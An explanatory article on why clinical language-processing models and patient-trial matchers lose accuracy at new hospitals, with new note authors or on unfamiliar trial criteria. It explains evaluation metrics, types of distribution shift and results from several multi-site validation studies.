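# Why clinical language models lose accuracy at new hospitals and on new trial criteria, and whether augmented training data helps

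## What do these models do, and what counts as unseen data?

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) is software that extracts or classifies information from the text in patient records. Hospitals and researchers use it to find facts that nobody entered as a code, such as the severity of a disease, and to judge whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Many of these programs learn from records that experts have labelled. They are often less accurate on records from another hospital, or on the entry criteria of a trial that was not in the training data. One proposed remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered or generated examples to the real training data. Researchers now often use large language models to write these examples. Whether augmentation helps depends on how the new data differ from the training data, since a model can improve on new patients at its own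 hospital without improving at another.

### Records and criteria

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a health service builds up on a patient over one or more visits. *Electronic health record (EHR)*, from the US government's eCQI Resource Center, lists progress notes, diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and radiology images among its possible contents, and *Electronic Health Records*, an official US guide, adds billing data. Staff enter part of the record as codes from standard lists of diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The rest is free text, which varies greatly in form. *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems for Population Health* (Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues, 2023) contrasts discharge summaries, which typically have complete sentences and clear sections, with intensive care progress notes, where long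 runs of digits have no labels separating vital signs from ventilator settings.

Trial screening needs the free text because the codes leave so much out. *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record*, a 2013 analysis of 15 trials at five hospitals, found a structured field for only about half of the patient characteristics that the trials asked about. Staff had filled in those fields for about two thirds of patients, so overall completeness was 35%. Age and gender were recorded for 90% of patients, but other illnesses and medication for about 10%. Those figures are old, but the problem has lasted. *Piloting an automated clinical trial eligibility surveillance and provider alert system* (Meystre, Heider and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment on breast cancer trials in which 96% of the eligibility information appeared only in narrative text.

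A trial's eligibility criteria are the inclusion and exclusion rules that determine who may join. *Multi-arm Optimization of Stroke Thrombolysis (MOST)* (2018), a trial of two drugs given on top of clot-dissolving treatment for stroke, has 5 inclusion criteria and 28 exclusion criteria. One inclusion criterion reads "NIHSS score ≥ 6 prior to IV thrombolysis". The NIHSS is a bedside rating of stroke severity, so a program has to find the score and confirm that it was recorded before the clot-dissolving drug was given. One exclusion criterion reads "Previous stroke in the past 90 days", which requires the date of an earlier stroke that another hospital may have treated. Another excludes patients with any serious illness that the investigator felt would make treatment too hazardous. The record can contain evidence of such an illness, but whether the gravity of it rules out treatment is the investigator's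 judgment.

### The matching task

Patient-trial matching means deciding from a patient's record whether the patient meets a trial's eligibility criteria. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *COMPOSE*, state the task formally. Let P be the patient's record and c a single criterion. The matcher gives each pair one of three labels:

ŷ(c, P) ∈ {match, mismatch, unknown}

The patient fits the trial only if ŷ = match for every inclusion criterion and ŷ = mismatch for every exclusion criterion. For example, a stroke patient with an NIHSS score of 9 and no earlier stroke gets "match" on the inclusion rule quoted above and "mismatch" on the exclusion rule, and both labels support eligibility. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2023) describe the same task in words in *Large Language Models for Healthcare Data Augmentation*, but their formula requires "match" on the exclusion criteria too. Anyone comparing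 the two sets of labels first has to swap "match" and "mismatch" on the exclusion criteria in one set.

"Unknown" is for cases that the record cannot settle. One lung cancer trial that Gao and colleagues examined requires lungs strong enough for surgery and an available tumour sample. Their insurance claims data could not establish either, so the network output "unknown". Under the strict rule, one such answer excludes the patient. To create training examples of "unknown", however, Gao and colleagues paired patients with criteria drawn at random from other trials, and Yuan and colleagues did much the same. A network can learn from such pairs to detect a criterion that belongs to the wrong trial, but this is quite different from detecting that a record lacks a fact.

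Researchers score matchers at the criterion level, where each patient-criterion pair counts separately, or at the trial level, where only the final verdict counts. The two scores can differ widely. The COMPOSE network labelled 94.5% of pairs correctly but got 83.7% of trial verdicts right. Its trials had an average of about 17 criteria, so if errors had been independent, it would have got only about 38% (0.945¹⁷) of verdicts right. The errors must have been concentrated, either in particular patients and criteria or in the randomly drawn "unknown" pairs, which don't affect the trial verdict.

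Matchers come in three broad kinds. Rule-based systems run hand-written queries against the record. In the pilot by Meystre and colleagues, experts wrote between 7 and 29 rules for each of five trials. Trained networks such as COMPOSE convert the record and the criterion into vectors (lists of numbers) and learn to predict the label by comparing them. Prompted models are large language models that read the notes and the criteria and answer by following instructions, without training on the task.

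### Scoring a matcher, and what its errors cost

In *Translating evidence into practice*, Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) adapted a prompted matcher called TrialGPT to run inside UT Health San Antonio and tested it on 149 patients for one trial. Experts had judged 11 of them eligible. A small confusion table compares the matcher's output with the experts' judgments.

| | Experts: eligible | Experts: ineligible |
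|---|---|---|
| Matcher: eligible | 9 | 3 |
| Matcher: ineligible | 2 | 135 |

Precision is the share of the matcher's positive verdicts that are correct, here 9 out of 12, or 75.0%. Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of truly eligible patients that the matcher finds, here 9 out of 11, or 81.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.78 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a matcher cannot get a high F1 by declaring everyone eligible.

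F1 for the ineligible class is calculated the same way. Of the matcher's 137 negative verdicts, 135 were right, and it recognised 135 of the 138 ineligible patients, which gives an F1 of 0.98. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, 0.88 here, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The matching task has three labels, so its macro-F1 averages three scores. Accuracy instead gives each patient equal weight, so the common class has more influence. The matcher's 144 correct verdicts out of 149 give an accuracy of 96.6%, but a program that rejected every patient would have reached 92.6% without finding any eligible patients.

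All of these scores depend on a cut-off. The San Antonio system gave each patient a number and counted 2 or more as a match. The two eligible patients it missed scored about 1.7, so a lower cut-off would have accepted both, along with any ineligible patients in the same range. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen eligible patient scores higher than a randomly chosen ineligible one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The curve plots recall against the share of ineligible patients wrongly accepted. The confusion table gives one point on it, with recall of 81.8% and 2.2% of ineligible patients wrongly accepted. Joining that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives a rough AUC of 0.90.

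With only 11 eligible patients these figures are loose. Syed and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for recall at 52.3% to 94.9%.

The two kinds of error have different consequences. A false positive wastes staff time. A coordinator in San Antonio needed about 20 minutes to review one patient's chart by hand, and Meystre and colleagues cite a range from 10 minutes to more than two hours per patient and trial. More is wasted if nobody catches the error before formal screening. For early-phase cancer trials, *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* cites a cost of $25,000 and up to 8.5 hours of staff time per failed screening. A false positive can also put a patient at risk. One of the three in San Antonio was a patient whose heart disease had recently worsened, which the protocol excluded for safety.

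A false negative is harder to notice than a false positive, because nobody reviews the patients the matcher rejects, so they are never offered the trial. Joseph Unger and colleagues pooled 35 studies and found that 55% of cancer patients agreed to join a trial when offered one, as Physician's Weekly (2020) reported. At that rate, a trial loses about one participant for every two eligible patients the matcher misses. Human screeners also miss many eligible patients. In a subset of 55 San Antonio patients that contained all 11 eligible ones, manual screening found 4 of them.

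However, Unger has also presented pooled figures in which 55.6% of cancer patients had no trial available to them and another 21.5% were ineligible for the trial that was available. A more accurate matcher could have helped only the remaining patients, who were fewer than a quarter of the total.

### Four senses of "unseen"

Nearly every published score comes from data that the model did not train on, so calling data "unseen" is not very informative by itself. Medical statisticians distinguish internal validation, which uses other patients from the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, which uses patients from another place or time. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* describes these as tests of in-distribution and out-of-distribution generalisation, respectively. Tamang and colleagues point out that randomly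 splitting one dataset, a common practice, means training and testing a model on the same population. Gao and colleagues held out 30% of their patients in this way but did not hold out any trials, so their 83.7% result measures performance on new patients for trials that the model had already seen in training.

*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* divides external validation into temporal validation (the same hospital at a later date), geographical validation (other hospitals or countries) and domain validation (very different patients, such as children instead of adults). This scheme suits models whose only input is the patient. A matcher also takes a criterion as input, and the criterion can be unfamiliar even when the patient and the hospital are not, so four cases need separate names.

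| What is new | What can stay the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The disease and the trial | A stroke matcher moves to a hospital whose doctors write notes differently |
| The patient population | The hospital and the trial's wording | A matcher built on adults screens adolescents |
| The trial, in a familiar disease | The hospital, the patients and most of the medical vocabulary | A matcher trained on five stroke trials screens for a sixth |
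| The disease | The hospital | A stroke matcher screens for a lung cancer trial |

Using a model in a new setting often combines several of these cases, and a new hospital nearly always has somewhat different patients. Success in one case is weak evidence about the others, and it is limited evidence even within that case. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a favourable result at one outside site does not justify calling a model valid everywhere.

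### Three ways the data can shift

Machine-learning researchers describe such differences by how the data's distribution changes. A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of the input, x, and the correct answer, y. For a matcher, x is the record together with the criterion, and y is the label. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) set out the standard types of shift in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*.

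Under covariate shift, P(x), the distribution of inputs, changes while P(y|x), the probability of an answer given the input, stays the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tests predictions across real US hospitals that differ in this way. One has younger patients and more African American patients, while another has older patients and more whose ethnicity is unknown or "other". A model then receives more cases of a kind that was rare in its training data, though the right answer for any given patient has not changed.

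Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each answer, while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, when a disease can become more common but look the same in those who have it. The best prediction for an individual still changes. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 5% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has it with probability 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If 30% of patients have the disease, that probability rises to 77%, and a model trained when the disease was rarer will underestimate it and miss cases.

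In concept shift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) does not, so the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, in 2016 the clinical definition of sepsis moved from markers of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. A patient with inflammation and healthy organs could count as septic under the old definition but not under the new one. The correct label for a matcher to give that patient on the criterion "no sepsis" would then change, even though the patient's record and the criterion's wording stayed the same.

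Authors use these names differently. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) applies "label shift" to a change in P(y|x), which most others call concept shift. Butler and colleagues consider mixtures of shifts the norm in healthcare. They describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals' monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient. Reweighting the training data to resemble the new patients, a standard correction for covariate shift, barely changes accuracy. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

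A shift does the most damage when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example of brain scans from two hospitals. One has a large neurology unit, many Alzheimer's patients and a more powerful scanner, while the other has few such patients and an ordinary scanner. A model trained on the pooled images can learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. It will score well on new patients from the same two hospitals but fail at a third that uses the powerful scanner for every patient.

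### The share of the gap closed

Augmentation can raise a score on unseen data and still leave most of the loss in place. A useful measure divides the gain by the loss:

share of the gap closed = (augmented score on unseen data − unaugmented score on unseen data) ÷ (unaugmented score at home − unaugmented score on unseen data)

In an invented example, a matcher trained without augmentation has an F1 of 0.85 at its home hospital and 0.65 at a new one, a drop of 0.20. Adding synthetic text (written by a language model) to the training data raises the F1 at the new hospital to 0.70. The share of the gap closed is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. A negative share would mean that augmentation lowered the F1 at the new hospital.

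The formula deliberately uses the home score without augmentation. If augmentation also raised the home score from 0.85 to 0.90, the gap between the two hospitals would still be 0.20, and the model would have become better in general without becoming more portable. Both scores at the new hospital must come from the same test set, and all the scores must use the same metric. The ratio is unstable when the drop is small. The trial-level F1 that Yuan and colleagues report for their unaugmented network has a spread of 0.019 over three runs. A change of that size in the augmented score shifts the share by about 10 percentage points when the drop is 0.20 and by almost 50 when the drop is 0.04.

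## How much accuracy is lost when a model moves to another hospital?

When researchers tested one model at two hospitals, the reported loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that variation comes from real differences between tasks, and the rest comes from how researchers chose the test notes at the new hospital. That choice can make a model look less portable than it is.

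### How the choice of test notes inflates the loss

*The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023) gives unusually detailed results for 15 teams that competed to extract information from social history, the part of a note that covers smoking, alcohol, drugs, work and housing. Some of the notes came from MIMIC-III, a public set of de-identified critical-care records from one Boston hospital, and covered 2001 to 2012. The others came from two University of Washington medical centres and covered 2008 to 2019.

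Each program had to find triggers, which are words or phrases such as "cocaine" that signal an event, and then fill in each event's arguments. Some arguments are labels from a fixed list, such as whether drug use is current, past or none. Others are exact pieces of text, such as "2 packs". The overall F1 pools triggers and arguments. A Microsoft team had the highest score in all three parts of the competition, using a language model that writes the extracted facts as structured text.

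| Training notes | Test notes | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 373 from MIMIC-III, random sample | 0.901 |
| MIMIC-III | 2,010 from Washington, mostly chosen for difficulty | 0.774 |
| MIMIC-III and Washington | 518 from Washington, random sample | 0.889 |

The model's score fell by 0.127 when it moved to Washington, and was 0.115 higher there with Washington notes in the training data. The two Washington scores come from different test sets, so we can't conclude that the added notes recovered 91% of the loss.

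The difference comes from active learning, a method of choosing which notes experts should label. The organisers' version favoured notes that differed from one another in vocabulary and notes for which a simple classifier's predictions were least certain. This selected more patients who were homeless or used several drugs. Such notes make good training data, which is why the organisers originally picked them, but the second part of the competition used them as test data. About 1,380 of the 2,010 test notes came from active learning, so the score of 0.774 mostly reflects performance on hard cases.

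The other part of that test set included a random sample of 259 notes, which allows a fairer comparison with MIMIC-III. The top three teams' F1 was lower on these notes than on MIMIC-III by 0.04 for triggers and by 0.07 for both kinds of argument. These drops are between a third and a little over half of the headline loss.

Even this smaller loss reflects differences in the kind of notes as well as the change of hospital. The MIMIC-III notes were discharge summaries of critical-care patients, while about 70% of the pool of Washington notes came from emergency departments. Some of the recovery to 0.889 may come from having more examples of any kind, because adding the Washington notes more than doubled the training set, from 1,504 notes to 3,514.

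A high score on the home hospital's notes (MIMIC-III) did not guarantee a high score on the Washington notes. The University of Florida's team came second on MIMIC-III with 0.893 but fourth on the Washington notes with 0.736. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia team scored lower than Florida on MIMIC-III, with 0.879, but higher on the Washington notes, with 0.766.

The loss also varied by type of event. On the random Washington notes, the programs still did well on alcohol, drugs, tobacco and employment. They did much worse on living status, where scores fell by 0.14 for triggers and 0.17 for labels. Lybarger and colleagues traced many of these errors to wording that was rare or absent in MIMIC-III. For example, "Lives in a private residence" does not show whether the patient lives alone, so the experts recorded no event, but the programs often did. The programs also missed homeless patients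 whom Washington staff described as "undomiciled" or as staying at a named shelter.

Some labels were difficult at both hospitals. Programs did best on facts with nearly fixed wording, such as "retired" or a denial of tobacco use, and worse on current or past drug use, disability and homelessness. Notes that described several events of the same type were harder than notes with one. An average F1 can therefore hide poor results for the patients with the most serious social problems. A trial that excludes current drug users would depend on one of the harder labels.

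### Finding a fact and interpreting it

*Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* (Xie, Terman and colleagues, 2023) separates two tasks that the competition's overall score combines. The researchers fine-tuned encoder models, which are smaller language models of the BERT family that output labels or mark passages of text, on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. One task was to classify each patient as seizure-free, having seizures or impossible to classify. The other was to mark the text that gave the frequency of seizures and the date of the last one. The researchers then ran the models, without further training, on 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan.

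Agreement with human reviewers on the classification task fell by 0.12. Extraction scores barely changed, falling from 0.90 to 0.89 for seizure frequency and from 0.88 to 0.87 for the date of the last seizure.

This is probably because extraction depends on recognising a phrase such as "3 seizures in the last 6 months", which specialists at both hospitals would write in much the same way. Classification requires the model to apply a definition, under which a patient was seizure-free if they had had no seizures in the past year or since the last visit, whichever was more recent. The model therefore has to compare the date of the last seizure with the date of a visit, and the evidence may be spread over several sentences.

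An analysis of the Pennsylvania notes supports this explanation. Xie and colleagues separately measured how closely the key sentence in each test note and the text around it resembled the training notes. Correct classification was more strongly associated with similarity in the surrounding text, and correct extraction with similarity in the key sentence. Privacy rules kept the Michigan notes out of this analysis, so the explanation is an inference for that hospital.

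Some of the classification loss may instead come from how the researchers extracted passages from the notes. The models could process only about 1,500 characters, which at Pennsylvania came from the section on the patient's recent history. Some Michigan notes had no such heading, so the researchers searched for other phrases that might mark where the history began. Only 85% of the resulting passages contained all the correct information, so the models could lack details needed to classify a patient.

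The extraction result is also less certain than it appears. About two thirds of the Michigan notes gave no seizure frequency and about half gave no date, so the models could score well partly by returning nothing. A single reviewer checked the models' output instead of marking up the notes beforehand, which may have made the reviewer more likely to accept borderline answers. With 100 notes, sampling error alone could shift a score near 0.9 by about 0.06 either way. A large drop in extraction performance is very unlikely, but a loss of a few points is quite possible.

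Brain scan reports show a similar split. In *Development and Validation of a Model to Identify Critical Brain Injuries*, Torres-Lopez, Rovenolt and colleagues (2022) built a two-stage program from 3,361 head CT reports at Yale. The first stage marks words that name an injury, give its size or location, or express negation or doubt. The second uses rules to decide whether each injury is present, possibly present or absent. The researchers tested the program on about 500 reports each from Massachusetts General and the University of Wisconsin.

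| Move | Finding the text | Interpreting it |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy notes, Pennsylvania to Michigan | 0.90 to 0.89 (frequency), 0.88 to 0.87 (last seizure) | Down 0.12 |
| Head CT reports, Yale to outside hospitals | 0.988 to 0.990 (Massachusetts General), 0.966 (Wisconsin) | 0.962 to 0.928 |
| Social history, MIMIC-III to random Washington notes | Down 0.04 (triggers) | Down 0.07 (labels) |

A second version of the CT program's first stage, built on a BERT-type model, lost less accuracy at Wisconsin, with an F score of 0.982 there and 0.984 at the original site. The interpretation stage's score fell by 0.034, which nearly doubled its shortfall from a perfect score, from 0.038 to 0.072.

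In all three cases, accuracy fell more for interpreting terms than for finding them, partly because errors accumulate. A program that misses the word "hemorrhage" cannot classify the hemorrhage as present. One exception is the social history competition, where scores for extracting exact stretches of text such as "2 packs" fell by 0.07, as much as scores for the labels.

Patient-trial matching involves both steps, for example when a matcher checks the stroke trial's rule on severity scores. The larger losses in the right-hand column are therefore the better guide to how much accuracy a matcher might lose, although none of these three studies tested a matcher.

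A system can still interpret notes accurately at a new hospital if the hospitals share the same conventions. In *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, Han, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested the Mayo Clinic's hand-written rules for hip-replacement notes at Michigan and Iowa. The rules identify the surgical approach (the direction from which the surgeon reaches the joint) and the fixation (whether cement holds the implant in place). At the Mayo Clinic, they were 99.2% accurate for approach and 90.7% for fixation. At Michigan, before any local changes, they were 96.6% and 95.7% accurate. Local staff then used a separate set of training notes to add keywords and adjust the rules, and accuracy rose to 99% and 98%.

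At Iowa, after similar refinement, the rules were 100% accurate for approach, 98% for fixation and 92% for the bearing surface (the materials that rub together in the new joint). Han and colleagues attribute the good transfer to a shared vocabulary and logic. For example, if a note describes a cemented femur and an uncemented shell, the fixation is "hybrid" at any of the three hospitals. Interpreting the note is close to looking up a combination of words in a table.

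Some of these accuracies overstate performance because one answer was so common. In the Iowa test set, 49 of the 50 operations were uncemented, and the rules misclassified the only hybrid one. A program that always answered "uncemented" would also have scored 98%. The larger Michigan test set is more informative because it contained 30 hybrid operations. The rules recognised 23 of them before refinement and 26 afterwards.

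### A different author can matter more than a different hospital

The Michigan epilepsy notes came from the same kind of specialist as the training notes. Xie and colleagues also kept the hospital the same and changed the kind of author. Classification agreement fell by 0.17 on notes by Pennsylvania neurologists who did not specialise in epilepsy, and by 0.29 on notes by doctors and other staff outside neurology. The larger loss is more than twice the loss from moving to Michigan.

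Extraction also got worse on notes by non-specialists. In those that contained an answer, F1 for the two extraction tasks fell by at least 0.11. When notes without an answer were included, F1 for seizure frequency was 0.12 higher on the notes from outside neurology than on the specialists' notes. This was because only 7% of them gave a frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists' notes, and the models were good at recognising when there was nothing to extract.

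The hip-replacement rules had a similar weakness. They worked on another hospital's hip-replacement notes, but when Michigan researchers ran them on notes from 523 hip arthroscopies, the rules wrongly reported a surgical approach in 58 of them, or 11%. The categories of surgical approach do not apply to arthroscopies, which are keyhole operations.

A result from a second hospital therefore applies mainly to the kinds of notes the researchers tested there. This is a particular problem for trial matching, because a patient's eligibility can depend on notes from a family doctor, an emergency nurse and several specialists. A matcher that transfers well on oncologists' notes could still make errors on a cardiologist's notes about heart disease.

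### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison and has enough data to separate the effect of time from the effect of place. The researchers trained a classifier on emergency triage notes that the Royal Melbourne Hospital recorded from 2012 to 2017. The program corrects spelling and expands slang, then classifies each note by its words and short phrases. They tested it on 329,655 later notes from the same hospital and 316,877 notes from Latrobe Regional Hospital, 150 km from Melbourne. The same team of annotators labelled both sets using one definition of self-harm.

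| | Melbourne, 2012–2017 | Melbourne, 2018–2021 | Latrobe, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, so the area under it falls when positive predictions become less reliable. The area did not change over four more years at the same hospital, but it fell by 0.06 when the model moved to Latrobe.

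The ordinary AUC shows no loss because self-harm is rare. About 1.7% of the Latrobe notes, or some 5,400, described it. At the precision and recall in the table, the program missed about 1,450 of these and raised about 1,600 false alarms. With Melbourne's original precision and recall, it would have missed about 1,130 and raised about as many false alarms. The hundreds of extra false alarms lower precision substantially, but the AUC uses the share of notes without self-harm that are wrongly flagged. There are more than 311,000 such notes, so this share rises only from about 0.4% to 0.5%. Few patients are eligible for any given trial, so a high AUC could hide the same problem in a model that matches patients to trials.

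Accuracy at Latrobe also varied over time. Precision dropped in early 2017 and did not recover for about two years, and recall declined from the second half of 2020. A test on a few months of notes could therefore have given a noticeably better or worse result than the average. Rozova and colleagues needed six years of labelled Latrobe notes to train a local model that matched the Melbourne score. They estimate that this would take 6,320 hours of work.

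Several recent studies have tested fine-tuned large language models on unfamiliar notes. *MedSlice* (2025) reports that small models trained on fewer than 500 notes to divide notes into sections performed strongly on another institution's progress notes. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* describes a model that extracts heart conditions from scan reports. Its scores were generally slightly lower on an external set than at the main campus. On the external set, average F1 was 0.78 for detecting the conditions, 0.97 for identifying how certain the report was about them, and 0.96 for identifying their severity.

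Larger models may transfer better than smaller ones even when both score similarly on their original data. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3 to assign sentences from adult intensive-care notes to categories. Both had a macro-F1 above 92% on MIMIC-III. After tests on neonatal intensive-care notes, the researchers concluded that sufficient model capacity is critical for this kind of transfer. The study mainly changed the patient population, so it is only indirect evidence about moving between hospitals.

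Prompted models can also score lower at one hospital than at another, even though they aren't trained on the task at either. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared methods of sorting patients' online enquiries into eight classes. A trained classifier's weighted F1 (an average in which common classes count for more) fell from 0.680 on its home platform to 0.582 on another. The scores of two prompted models, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-II, fell by about 0.20, to 0.39.

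The prompted models had not learned the task from either platform's labelled enquiries, so their lower scores on the second set suggest that it was harder to classify. This probably explains some of the trained classifier's loss too, although the researchers attribute all of these losses to the change of platform. Running a prompted model on both sets helps to show whether a trained model has adapted too closely to one hospital or the test set is difficult for any model. The two prompted models are far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

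Nearly all the scores above measure agreement with what a human reader found in the text. Agreement with the patient's actual circumstances can be far lower, even without a change of hospital. In *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a program that extracts social problems from notes at University of Florida Health, where researchers had developed it. Its F1 was above 0.90 on notes labelled by experts, but its average F1 over nine topics was about 0.10 when compared with 414 patients' answers to a confidential survey. It identified none of the 22 patients who reported unstable housing.

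Wang and colleagues could not determine how much of this was due to the program, since staff may never have written the facts down. The survey is also an imperfect standard. Patients' answers to it agreed only modestly with their answers to a second questionnaire in the health record (average F1 of about 0.20). If staff at a new hospital record less, a model could keep all of its measured accuracy there and still describe the patients poorly.

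### How often researchers test at a second hospital

Most published models have no score from an outside hospital. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026), the newest count, reviewed 226 studies published between January 2014 and March 2024. Only 21 (9.3%) tested a system on external data, 158 did not, and the rest gave too little information to tell. About 71% used documents from a single institution, and none used documents from more than one country.

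Reviews of narrower tasks also found little external validation. *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts* (Kersloot, van Putten and colleagues, 2020) examined 77 studies of programs that link phrases in notes to standard medical terms. Of these, 68 had no external validation and 22 had no test on unseen data at all. In 23 studies the researchers claimed their algorithm was generalisable, but only 5 of those included an external test. *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing* (Murphy, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2023) found external validation in 1 of 29 studies on detecting harm from drugs.

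These counts mostly cover work from before large language models became common in clinical research, and practice may have improved since. They also mean that the losses described above come from a small and possibly unrepresentative group of models. Evidence on trial matching is even scarcer, as only 16 of the 226 cancer studies that Kayira and colleagues reviewed aimed to match patients to trials or research cohorts.

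## Why does the same patient look different in another hospital's records?

A patient's record depends on the illness, but also on who writes the notes, what software they use and how the hospital assigns codes. If the writer, software or coding changes, a model gets different input for the same illness. Hospitals also have different patients and treat them differently. These real differences need different remedies from differences in recording, and a hospital that confuses the two can make a model worse.

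### Where the words in a note come from

Doctors type only a small part of many notes. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.7 million outpatient notes from Oregon Health & Science University. In 2018, on average, 56% of a note's text came from templates, 15% was copied and 29% was typed. A template is a prepared outline that can import test results and drug lists. It can also insert default examination findings that the doctor never checked.

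Template text can mislead a model used at a new hospital. Suppose one hospital's template puts "no chest pain" in every note unless the doctor deletes it, while doctors elsewhere type the phrase only after asking the patient. The template's phrase is weak evidence that the patient has no chest pain, much weaker than the same phrase typed by a doctor.

Copying causes a different problem, because old facts stay in new notes. In 2009, the median note in Oregon was 48% identical to the same author's previous note on the patient. By 2018, that figure had risen to 59%. Xie and colleagues warn that copied passages in their epilepsy notes could be out of date or contradict newer text. A matcher looking for the date of a patient's last seizure could easily take it from such a passage.

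Notes also vary within a hospital. Oregon doctors typed 34% of the text in primary care notes but 22% in adult specialty notes, and trainees' notes were about 26% longer than those of other staff in similar circumstances. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* reports that two University of Washington hospitals share a template for general medicine, but that oncology, cardiology and geriatrics have their own.

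Notes on the same patient vary with who writes them. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (2026) compared notes that psychiatrists and internists wrote on identical cases of depression and schizophrenia, measuring how much editing would turn one note into another. The two specialties' notes formed separate clusters in both cases. Because the patients' facts were fixed, the difference must come from the writers. Notes that language models wrote about the same cases differed substantially from those of both specialties.

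That result matters because many doctors now use AI scribes, which draft a note from a recording of the consultation. At one large academic health network, nearly all eligible doctors adopted a scribe within about a year and accepted the vast majority of its drafts. The effect on note length depends on the setting. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) links scribes to notes that were 690 characters shorter, while *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (2025) reports that notes grew by 30 to 50 words in other settings. Soon after a hospital buys a scribe, its notes can therefore differ from those its own model was trained on.

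### What goes wrong when a program moves

*Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) reports many practical problems from a one-year pilot in the eMERGE network, a group of US health centres that use patient records for genetic research. Nine sites added clinical NLP to six existing sets of rules for identifying patients with particular conditions. For each condition, one site developed the program and at least one other checked its results against patients' charts.

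Finding the right documents was often harder than reading them. A program might need "radiology notes", but the sites had no ready-made category for these. Staff had to match local document types to the program's by hand, and they had similar trouble with departments and note sections. At one site that tested the rules for atopic dermatitis (eczema), many dermatology records were on paper and had never been converted to searchable text, so the program missed many patients whom a better language model would also have missed.

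Some notes included general educational material for patients. This lowered accuracy at some sites, presumably because a leaflet on a disease mentions its symptoms whether or not the patient has them. Punctuation also caused errors, with programs treating a colon as the end of a statement at some sites and as the start of a list at others. Negation was the most common language problem. For example, one program counted a patient as a case because of the words "atrial fibrillation/flutter is no longer present".

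Dates are unreliable in some collections too. Tamang and colleagues examined a registry that combines notes from more than 260 rheumatology practices using over 20 different record systems. Some notes had dates as early as 1800 or as late as 8018. A criterion such as "previous stroke in the past 90 days" is impossible to check against a note with an invalid date unless the date appears elsewhere. The registry's notes were also short, averaging about 35 words in 2018, and the most common length was two words.

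Despite these problems, adding NLP usually helped the eMERGE programs. Recall for lupus rose from 79% to 91%, while precision fell from 99% to 96%. For patients with both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, recall rose from 38% to 54%, but the program did worse at the second site. Pacheco and colleagues suspect this happened because of how its machine-learning component used feature counts. A hospital that writes more notes per patient could produce higher counts for the same illness.

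The results were less encouraging for familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol, where precision fell from 96–98% to 74–96% even though NLP was added to raise it. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pacheco and colleagues' statement that lupus was the only condition for which overall performance declined in any respect.

The eMERGE scores do not show how much accuracy the programs lost by moving, because the sites adjusted the programs before calculating the final results. A comparison of asthma records does show this. Researchers took a Mayo Clinic program for identifying children with asthma to Sanford Children's Hospital and studied 298 children from each. They also measured how similar the two hospitals' notes were, using cosine similarity:

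similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b list the weight of each word in each hospital's notes. A similarity of 1 means the words have the same relative weights, and 0 means the hospitals have no words in common. The similarity was 0.669 for words but 0.971 for asthma-related concepts, which group different expressions with the same meaning. The hospitals discussed nearly the same medical matters in noticeably different language. They also recorded asthma in different types of note.

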